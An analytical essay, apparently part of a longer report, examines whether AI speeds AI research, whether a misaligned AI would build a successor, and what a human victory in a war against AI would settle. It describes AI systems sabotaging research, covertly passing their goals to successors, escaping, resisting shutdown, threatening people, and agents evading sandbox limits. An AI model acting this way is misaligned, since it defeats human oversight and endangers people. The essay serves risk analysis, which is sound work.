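The clearest sign that AI is speeding up AI research would be algorithmic efficiency growing faster with each generation of AI while research staff and chips stayed the same. Suppose efficiency rose threefold in one year, fivefold in the next and tenfold in the third. Better AI would be the obvious explanation if staff and chips had stayed constant, but if the company had tripled both every year, the extra spending might explain much of the increase. Training pauses like those of 2026 also make the trend harder to interpret, because they lower the measured pace even if the feedback loop between AI and AI research is getting stronger.

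AI companies won't hold their resources constant for an experiment, but they could test how much a better model helps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers would work with a more capable model than others. If the models were only one index point apart, differences between the researchers could easily hide a 15% gain. With models ten points apart, the 15% threshold compounds to about a fourfold difference in research effort, which a trial might detect. Companies would also have to repeat the trial with later models, because the effect of each point is likely to change.

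Without such a trial, outsiders need several measures at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to equipment instead of people. If staff spent less time on research and the company spent more on running AI agents, automation would be increasing. Outsiders would still need efficiency figures to tell whether progress was speeding up as a result.

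A war against AI could make it easier to test whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research was sustaining itself, as long as the winners could inspect the surviving AI companies. If the fighting had stopped deliveries of new chips and the companies weren't hiring, that would rule out two of the main alternative explanations for faster progress. If algorithms still improved faster with each model, that would be strong evidence that the loop was sustaining itself.

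## Whether an AI system would want to build its successor

At present, companies decide when to build the next generation of AI, and AI systems do the research because people tell them to. The Willingness premise also covers systems that act on their own, and such a system might have good reason not to build a successor. Here, a system "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings.

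A system with goals of its own gains from a more capable successor only if the successor shares those goals. But the system may be no better than people at ensuring that. If it can't be sure, it has a reason not to build a successor, which could become a stronger rival.

### Salib's case for holding back

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that AI threatens people and applies it to AI systems that could build a successor. The argument has three premises, none of which depends on the builder being human. A capable system can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. It is also hard to *align* a system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its builder intended.

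Salib argues that a machine may gain no advantage from being able to copy its own goal into its successor, because the goal may refer to the system that has it. If training rewarded a system only for the paper clips it made itself, a successor with a copy of that goal would try to make its own paper clips, and the two would compete for metal.

Sharing credit for every paper clip would avoid the competition, but a system may learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

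A system trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a disaster by the original system's values because it would not value bending metal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many known examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as evidence about advanced AI. If the objection holds, AI systems have less to fear from their successors, and people have less to fear from AI. But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it, and Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat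 on tasks and misrepresent their work.

Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved AI. In three of the six possible orders, the system stops at some point until it can align its successors, and in the other three it improves without a pause. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment hardest, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

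That proviso makes the prediction hard to test while people are in charge. Salib pointed out that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, although it wasn't very good at AI research. Later models do a growing share of that research, so the ability to explain the risk came first, as he expected, but progress has not levelled off. A system that can explain the risk won't necessarily act on it. Salib also excludes systems that have no model of their own goals, which people could use as tools to improve AI, and today's systems may be closer to those.

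Even if Salib is right, the pause lasts only until the system learns to align its successors with itself. A successor loyal to a hostile system would be no safer for people. Salib hopes that people will solve alignment first.

### Omohundro's careful self-improver

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a talk based on it, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system with a goal, even a chess-playing robot, would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on their book's website, that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

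But Omohundro also saw the danger that worries Salib. A small change to a system's goals could make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro's example is a system that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. He expected systems to study themselves in detail, write down their goals exactly, and think hard before changing anything.

Omohundro and Salib agree that a system would want to keep its goals, but they differ on whether it could check that a successor had kept them. Omohundro's system can express its goals as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and then protect that rule. In a system made by today's methods, whatever goals it has are spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor the system can fully interpret, so the system can't find its goals to copy them out.

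Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might overcome this difficulty by learning to understand its own numbers, or by designing a much more comprehensible kind of AI. The second route would help only if the AI could also work out its present goals. If it could do both, the main reason Salib gives for an AI not to build its successor would disappear.

### Why a reasoner can't simply vouch for its successor

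Even a system that can inspect everything and makes no mistakes in logic has trouble proving that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in research announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling agent* is a system that approves the construction of another very like itself, which approves another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

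An AI system might be designed to act only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. If it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a successor whose every action it could work out beforehand would be little improvement. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is actually safe.

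Since the system and its successor use the same axioms, trusting the successor's proofs would require the system to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that it can't. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, they can prove "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" only when they already prove X. The system would therefore have to prove the safety of each of the successor's actions itself, which is the work it wanted to hand over. It could give the successor weaker axioms that it can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

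Relaxing the standard carelessly can also lead to the "procrastination paradox" described in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, in which a system puts off an important task forever. Each day, the system reasons that it needn't act because its future self will make sure the task gets done. In the paper's model, simple approaches either allow this mistake or fail to justify even obviously safe changes. The paper also discusses partial solutions.

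These results apply to systems that require proof, and no AI company works that way. Zhang and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. They also describe the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with tests or statistical estimates, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from acting without proof.

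Testing a successor would not rule out rare failures. If it passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. That would still allow 3,000 failures in a million actions, and a single one could be disastrous if it meant turning on its predecessor. The estimate also assumes that the successor behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. People have this problem with AI, and an AI system testing a cleverer successor would have it too.

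A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later invitation to work on tiling agents, suggests that Löb's theorem may matter less for systems that keep part of their learning algorithm fixed. Such a system could become very powerful without having to approve a completely new reasoner at each step.

### Improvements that leave the goals alone

A system might avoid the problem by improving its tools, running on faster chips or making more copies of itself. Writing a better search program is unlikely to change the system's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk for the system, though he thinks running much faster might eventually change its priorities. People would also be more likely to notice a system that had to build a chip factory.

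He is more doubtful about copies. Each copy might want success for itself, and large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend. Recent evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate quite well, at least for a while. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But they were doing similar tasks, so the incident doesn't show that they would keep cooperating if their interests conflicted.

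These improvements could make a hostile system much more dangerous without a successor. A thousand copies can attack more targets than one. But a given stock of chips can run only so many copies of a given model, and those copies can use the hardware only so efficiently. Going far beyond that probably means training a new model, which again raises the risk that the new model won't share the system's goals.

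### Rivals and systems with no stake

A system might build a risky successor because it expects a rival to build one anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the reasons advanced AI might seek power to arguments in neorealism, a theory of international relations. In that theory, states gather power because no higher authority protects them and they can't be certain what other states intend.

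Suppose two rival AI systems are each deciding whether to build a successor. A system that builds one has a 60% chance of achieving its goals, whatever its rival does. If neither builds one, both are certain to achieve their goals, but if only one does, the other has no chance. Holding back is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 60% likely to hold back too. Both systems could therefore prefer a world without successors and still build them, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

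Salib thinks AI systems might overcome this more easily than governments. There may be few of them at first, and they might show each other their code or predict what an identical copy will do. Sharing code helps only if the other system can understand it, and a successor is hard to check because its code is hard to understand. Salib also recognises that people may keep building new systems even if existing ones agree to stop.

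Some systems may not care whether a successor is built. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A system whose only goal is to finish a task by this evening gains nothing from a successor that will be ready in three months, so it has no motive to start one on its own. It also has no reason to fear a successor, so it lacks the motive for refusing that Salib describes and might build one without hesitation if that were the task.

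### When people order the work

As long as companies want better AI, a system's refusal may only delay its successor. The company can retrain the system, use another one or have people do the work. Salib notes that companies tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. A system that wanted to survive would therefore have to weigh helping to build its successor against letting others build it.

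This could lead to sabotage. Salib imagines AI systems adding bugs to researchers' code, spoiling their data or faking results that lead nowhere. A system could instead help build the successor and try to pass on its own goals, which is one way misaligned systems might "poison" the development of later ones, as Chan and colleagues put it. In one of the test questions for language models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the misaligned answer is to make a successor loyal to the model's own values while making it appear to follow the official specification. A model's answer to a written question is only weak evidence of what it would do during a real project. A system that tried to pass on its goals would also have to solve its own alignment problem while hiding the attempt from people.

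The Willingness premise holds if people keep giving the orders and the systems do most of the work properly. Salib's argument is strongest where people have lost that control, which a war against AI could cause.

### A system that is losing a war

Nobody has seen an AI system lose a war, so this section relies on reasoning about motives rather than observation. That reasoning assumes the system has lasting goals and can work on a successor without human help.

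To best achieve its goals, an AI system should build a successor if the chance that the successor shares those goals, multiplied by the chance that it would then win, exceeds the system's chance of success without one. Suppose that before the war the system has a 70% chance of achieving its goals on its own. It thinks that with a year for testing, a successor would be 60% likely to share those goals and, if it did, 80% likely to win. Building the successor would give the system only a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8), so it doesn't build one.

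Now suppose the system is losing and its own chance of winning has fallen to 5%. It has to skip most of the tests, so the successor is only 20% likely to share its goals, and 50% likely to prevail. That gives a 10% chance that a successor with the same goals prevails, twice the system's chance if it fights on alone. Building the successor is now the better choice, even though there is an 80% chance it will have different goals.

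So even if Salib is right about peacetime, a human victory could remove the restraint he describes. The successor would probably have different goals from its predecessor, so it might not continue the war. But people could still be in danger if those goals led it to seize resources or resist being shut down.

The system's motive to build a successor is strongest when it has the least time and hardware left to do so. If people will reach its last data centre in two months, a three-month training run would finish too late. Modifying an existing model would be quicker, but the gain would probably be smaller, and further training could still change the model's goals. Hiding a copy of itself would be faster and would keep its goals intact. People might then face the same system again rather than a stronger successor.

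An AI system might also threaten that, unless people stopped fighting, it would build a successor nobody could control. Omohundro allows an exception to his rule that systems protect their goals. In a conflict, a system might benefit from adopting a desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, because its threat to retaliate would then be credible. Threatening to build a successor could work similarly and might lead to bargaining, but people would then know to look for a training run.

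People losing to an AI system would have the same temptation. A government that expected defeat within months might order a more capable AI for its own defence and skip the checks it would insist on in peacetime. If that AI won the war, people would have defeated the first opponent by building a second one they had barely tested.

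## What a human victory would and would not settle

The value of defeating a generation of hostile AI depends on what happens before the next one appears. People need defences that improve quickly enough, which the Response gap premise rules out, and they need the war to have destroyed the means of building a successor, which the Persistence premise rules out.

### Defences that speed up and defences that wait

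Chan and colleagues expect the gap between attack and defence to depend on the kind of threat. Cyberattack and cyberdefence are both mostly software, so AI could speed up both and the two might keep pace. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

Suppose AI cuts the time to design either a pathogen or a vaccine against it from a year to a week, and manufacturing the vaccine takes another ten weeks. An outbreak that doubles every week would grow about a thousandfold during those ten weeks. Manufacturing would go from a small part of the defenders' schedule to nearly all of it, and better AI may do little to speed up manufacturing.

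Cyber defence has slow steps too, because organisations have to approve and install the fixes that software produces. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and a hospital needed 30 days to install the fix. AI cuts the attackers' time to one day but the hospital's only to 15, because staff still have to check that the fix doesn't disable any equipment. The hospital is now exposed for 14 days instead of none, even though it installs the fix sooner than before.

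Defenders also have to find out who is attacking them. In RAND's exercise, players learned after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the cyberattack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

People can reduce these delays by doing the slow work in advance. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, so they would come too late if people started only after the dangerous systems arrived. A vaccine factory that is already running helps against a virus nobody has designed yet. The winners of a war could likewise use the time before the next one to build defences that don't depend on knowing what the next opponent will be like.

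The most ambitious version of this idea is to make infrastructure so secure that even a superintelligence couldn't do catastrophic damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure this way. The same protection would work against a hostile government, a company trying to seize power, or someone misusing an AI model that anyone can download. It would also make a victory last, because it would not matter much who built the next hostile system. But these defences don't yet exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find another way to attack.

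### How people might win

What survives a war depends partly on how people fight it. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might act alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing specialised AI programs to fight the hostile one. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres.

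A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out circuits. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses might do more damage to the power grid than to the data centres, and people need the grid too. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

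Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has many alternative routes. One possible target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a program that had already stored the numerical addresses could keep communicating. Governments could instead disable the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important undersea cables. That would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some.

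The specialised programs are the most speculative option. Some would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed, an idea Vermeer calls "digital vermin". Others would find the hostile AI and delete it. Either kind might get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should therefore plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. He deliberately assumes a severe case, in which an AI is already spreading worldwide and may be able to survive without human maintenance. People would have better options against a system confined to a few known data centres.

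The methods he describes would also tend to produce incomplete victories. Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from communicating but wouldn't delete any of them, and people would eventually want to reconnect. After an electromagnetic pulse, the AI might restore itself from backups while people still lacked the computers they needed to fight it.

### What the next builders would start with

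Even if people deleted every hostile copy they could find, published methods, chips, factories and saved model files could all survive, as the Persistence premise assumes. Data centres are the easiest targets to find, but some are in or near cities, as Goldstein points out, so attacking them could kill a lot of people. A model file is much easier to hide, though it is useless without hardware to run it. The incentive to rebuild would also remain, because advanced AI would still offer economic and military advantages. These might be even greater for a country whose rivals had just lost most of their AI.

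Suppose the war destroys 90% of the world's AI computing power, but the methods survive. To recover, the remaining stock has to grow tenfold, or double about 3.3 times. That takes 3.3 years at one doubling a year, or 13 months at one every four months. If the whole industry could rebuild as fast as compute spending is growing at individual AI companies, by Epoch AI's figures, it would take 25 months at OpenAI's rate or 20 at Anthropic's. Destroying 99% would only double each of these times.

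Governments may need longer than that to agree on what to do. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, also about 3.3 years later. If people began work on a similar law on the day they won, it would come into force just as computing power recovered at the slower rate, and more than two years after it recovered at the faster one. Some of its rules might apply even later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. After a war, however, governments would probably act much more urgently.

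The recovery times also depend on whether the chip factories survive. If the stock of chips doubles every year, half the chips in use when the war begins were made in the year before it. If the factories kept producing at that rate, they would replace the missing 90% in about 22 months instead of 40. If the stock doubles every four months, they would take about seven months instead of 13. If the war destroyed the factories too, people might have to spend years rebuilding them before the stock could grow at all. Someone trying to prevent another war would therefore gain more from controlling the factories than from destroying chips that the factories could soon replace.

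Building a dangerous system might not require the world's supply of AI chips to recover fully. Suppose that a company trained the most capable prewar model on 5% of the world's AI chips, and that 10% of the chips survived the war. Half of the surviving chips would be enough to train the model again in the same time. Building a stronger one would take more chips, more time or better methods.

Better methods would also shorten the recovery. If the chip stock doubled every year and training efficiency doubled every nine months, developers could match their pre-war training capacity in about 17 months. Recovery would probably take longer than that, because researchers with a tenth of the chips would have fewer to spare for experiments. Still, the winners couldn't estimate how much time they had from the number of chips alone.

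### Stopping everyone else

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that one success with AI isn't enough, because other people will still be able to build dangerous systems. He was writing about developers who make a safe AI, but the same reasoning applies to people who win a war against AI. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Over time, he expects the same of weaker groups with a smaller share of the world's computing power.

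He therefore thinks the first developers of a safe AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips most often used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't do anything that drastic.

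Suppose six developers each have an independent 10% chance of producing a hostile AI in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 47%. If people defeat one developer's AI and close that company, the chance falls only to 41%. But if the war also frightens the other five into taking enough care to cut each one's risk to 1%, the chance falls to about 5%. A victory's effect on the other developers could therefore matter far more than the defeat of one hostile system.

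A war against AI would presumably change politics, which is a strong reply to the claim that victory would settle nothing. Limits on AI that seemed extreme beforehand might become popular, and politicians would find it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. But the change might not last, and it could vary between countries. A country that had suffered little damage might see the war mainly as a chance to get ahead.

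Governments could also stop later builders by controlling the supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because a government that controls the scarce material can limit what others build even if they know how to build it. Chip production is highly concentrated, with Taiwan at its centre. The paper proposes tracking shipments, keeping inventories, and adding features that reveal a chip's location. These controls would be easiest to impose just after a war, when few chips were left and governments had a good reason to cooperate.

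The main weakness of chip controls is that better software reduces the number of chips a developer needs. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and efficiency doubles every nine months, it will take only 625 in three years, and inspectors will have to look for much smaller projects. This is why Yudkowsky says restraint by the most powerful developers would only delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. He is probably right that chip controls wouldn't work permanently, but three years might be enough to build the slower defences.

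People could also decide not to rebuild. OpenAI showed on a small scale that developers can still interrupt AI development. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* reports that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools.

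So the people in charge of a leading AI company can still stop work on the next generation, and sometimes will even when they lose a lot by doing so. But these were the decisions of one company, OpenAI, which could reverse them at any time. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a two-week pause delays it by only about a tenth of a doubling. OpenAI also still controlled the computers it needed to stop, which might not be true in a war against AI.

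### Promises that neither side can trust

Goldstein explains why conflicts with AI could be hard to settle even if both sides would be better off making peace. Suppose people and an AI system are competing for resources worth 100. War would destroy 20, and people would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. If they fight, people can expect 48 (0.6 × 80) and the AI system 32 (0.4 × 80). Both would do better with a peaceful split of 58 to 42.

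If the AI system keeps improving and a year later has an 80% chance of winning, it could expect 64 from a war and would no longer be satisfied with 42. This gives people a reason to attack early. The AI system may be sincere when it makes the agreement, but it can't guarantee that it will have a reason to keep the agreement once it becomes stronger.

Self-improvement and off switches are two likely subjects of negotiation, and both make the problem worse because a concession on either changes the balance of power, and so changes what each side could demand next. Letting an AI system improve itself even a little also lets it become more powerful, while an AI system that accepts an off switch gives people power over it. An AI system that was losing a war could offer to surrender and stop building successors, but if people kept it running, they would need a way to check that it had stopped.

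Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI from improving AI. He cites research suggesting that a country has much less reason to start a preventive war if its rival has limited room to grow. Gradual shifts in power also seem less dangerous than sudden ones, presumably because the two sides can revise their agreement as they go.

A victory would at least remove some uncertainty. Goldstein points out that until people and AI have fought a war, neither side has a record to judge its chances by, and disagreement about who would win makes war more likely. The first war would provide a record, but if the next generation of AI was much stronger, that record would soon be out of date, and people might be overconfident because they had won.

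After a victory, governments would also have to trust one another not to rebuild. Suppose secretly rebuilding advanced AI would bring a country a benefit worth 100 if nobody noticed, and a penalty of 50 if other countries found out and stopped it. Cheating would be worthwhile on average unless the others had at least a two-thirds chance of catching it. If the penalty rose to 200, a one-third chance would be enough. An agreement therefore needs inspections that work fairly well, though not perfectly, and governments that will enforce the penalty.

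Hendrycks and colleagues think rival countries might enforce restraint without trusting each other. They argue that a country trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to the bombing of its data centres. After a war against AI, the same threat could deter a government from secretly building a successor. But sabotage works only against projects that rivals can find, and bombing a data centre could start a war between countries.

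### AI on the winning side

People might need AI to win the war, and might need it even more afterwards. AI systems could monitor data centres, look for flaws in software, and search computer networks for surviving copies. The winners could shut down every AI system as a precaution, but they would lose this help while a hostile copy might still be hidden somewhere. To leave their own systems running, they would have to be confident that those systems were on their side.

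One comment on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that the first human-level AI systems would have a much smaller advantage over people than people have over other animals, because people can already coordinate and share knowledge in ways other animals mostly can't. A reply objects that AI systems might coordinate far better than people, because they could copy themselves and exchange information very quickly. Defenders could use the same abilities if they had trustworthy AI. The outcome would then depend partly on which side had more chips, and just after a human victory that would probably be the human side.

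In the Palladium essay, Wolf Tivy argues instead that AI would end up in power whichever side won. He says the huge bureaucracies that countries built to fight the world wars became their regimes afterwards, even in the countries that lost. In his view, war puts enormous pressure on a society to promote whatever does the useful work, so if AI does that work, he expects a war to produce "AGI regimes". He also compares relying on superintelligent AI for protection to relying on mercenaries, who eventually realise that they hold the real power.

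In Tivy's argument, the AI that takes power could be the same one that helped people win, so no stronger successor is needed. His argument also suggests that victory would be worse than useless, since fighting the war would speed up the loss of human control. His historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. Wartime governments left large bureaucracies behind, but the United States closed its War Production Board within months of the end of the Second World War. Elected politicians could take back power from officials partly because they could replace those officials, whereas AI systems that ran the power grid, the army and most factories would be much harder to replace.

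Tivy is more persuasive about a long war than a short one. People who used AI for two months to find hidden copies of the enemy AI might be able to turn their own AI off afterwards, but this might no longer be possible if they had relied on it for food and defence for five years. The winners could reduce the danger by giving AI limited tasks and keeping enough trained people to take over from it, but this would make their defence slower.

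### Too fast to win, or slow enough to prepare

The argument that victory would settle nothing works only if AI improves at a moderate speed, as in Bostrom's moderate takeoff. If progress is very fast, people probably won't win the first war, and if it is slow, a victory gives them time to prepare.

Suppose people need two months to win a war and eight months afterwards to prepare for the next generation. If a new and much stronger generation appears every month, its successors arrive before people can defeat it. If generations are a year apart, people can be ready for the next one. Victory settles little only if the interval is longer than two months but shorter than eight. The table gives the range for other assumptions, counting both the war and the preparation from the arrival of a new generation or the moment of victory respectively:

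| Time needed to win | Time needed to prepare | Intervals at which people win but aren't ready |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 2 to 8 months |
| 2 months | 40 months | 2 to 40 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 6 to 8 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | none |

The range is wide if preparation takes as long as the EU's AI Act did, but it disappears if people can prepare faster than they can win. In the table, work on the next generation starts at the moment of victory. If that work is already under way, people have less time, and the upper end of the range rises. Training runs of about three months would put the shortest intervals inside the first two ranges, so the middle range isn't an unlikely case.

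If progress is accelerating, the interval between generations won't stay in that range. If each doubling of the software level S counts as a new generation, the interval in the earlier example with λ = 1 and r = 1.5 takes about 29 months to shrink from eight months to two. At r = 3.2 it takes about 16 months. At r = 1 the interval never changes, so people could remain in the dangerous range indefinitely. Faster acceleration therefore shortens the period when people could win a war and still be unprepared for the next one. After that period, they probably couldn't win at all.

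The table also assumes that every new generation is a serious new threat. If each one is only slightly better at fighting than the last, people could be unprepared for it and still win. If AI helps people prepare, the time they need could shrink along with the interval between generations, and they might never enter the dangerous range.

The first war could also happen before AI progress accelerates. People might defeat a system of roughly human ability, then let companies resume their research and fully automate it a year later. So an early victory is possible even if progress later compounds fast and produces successors very quickly. But people would have had a year to prevent the acceleration.

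*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a war that starts when a misaligned AI decides, much as Salib would predict, that designing its own successor is too risky, so it escapes and tries to protect itself. An AI that could safely build a much stronger successor would have good reason to wait before fighting. If a hostile system fights while people can still beat it, that is some evidence that it couldn't safely build one, though it might also have misjudged its chances or feared that people were about to shut it down.

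After a human victory, people would be more likely than the defeated system to build the next generation of AI. Human developers would have the surviving chips, the published methods and reasons to rebuild, but they could also choose not to. An AI is therefore most likely to be beatable when people have the most control over whether a stronger one follows.
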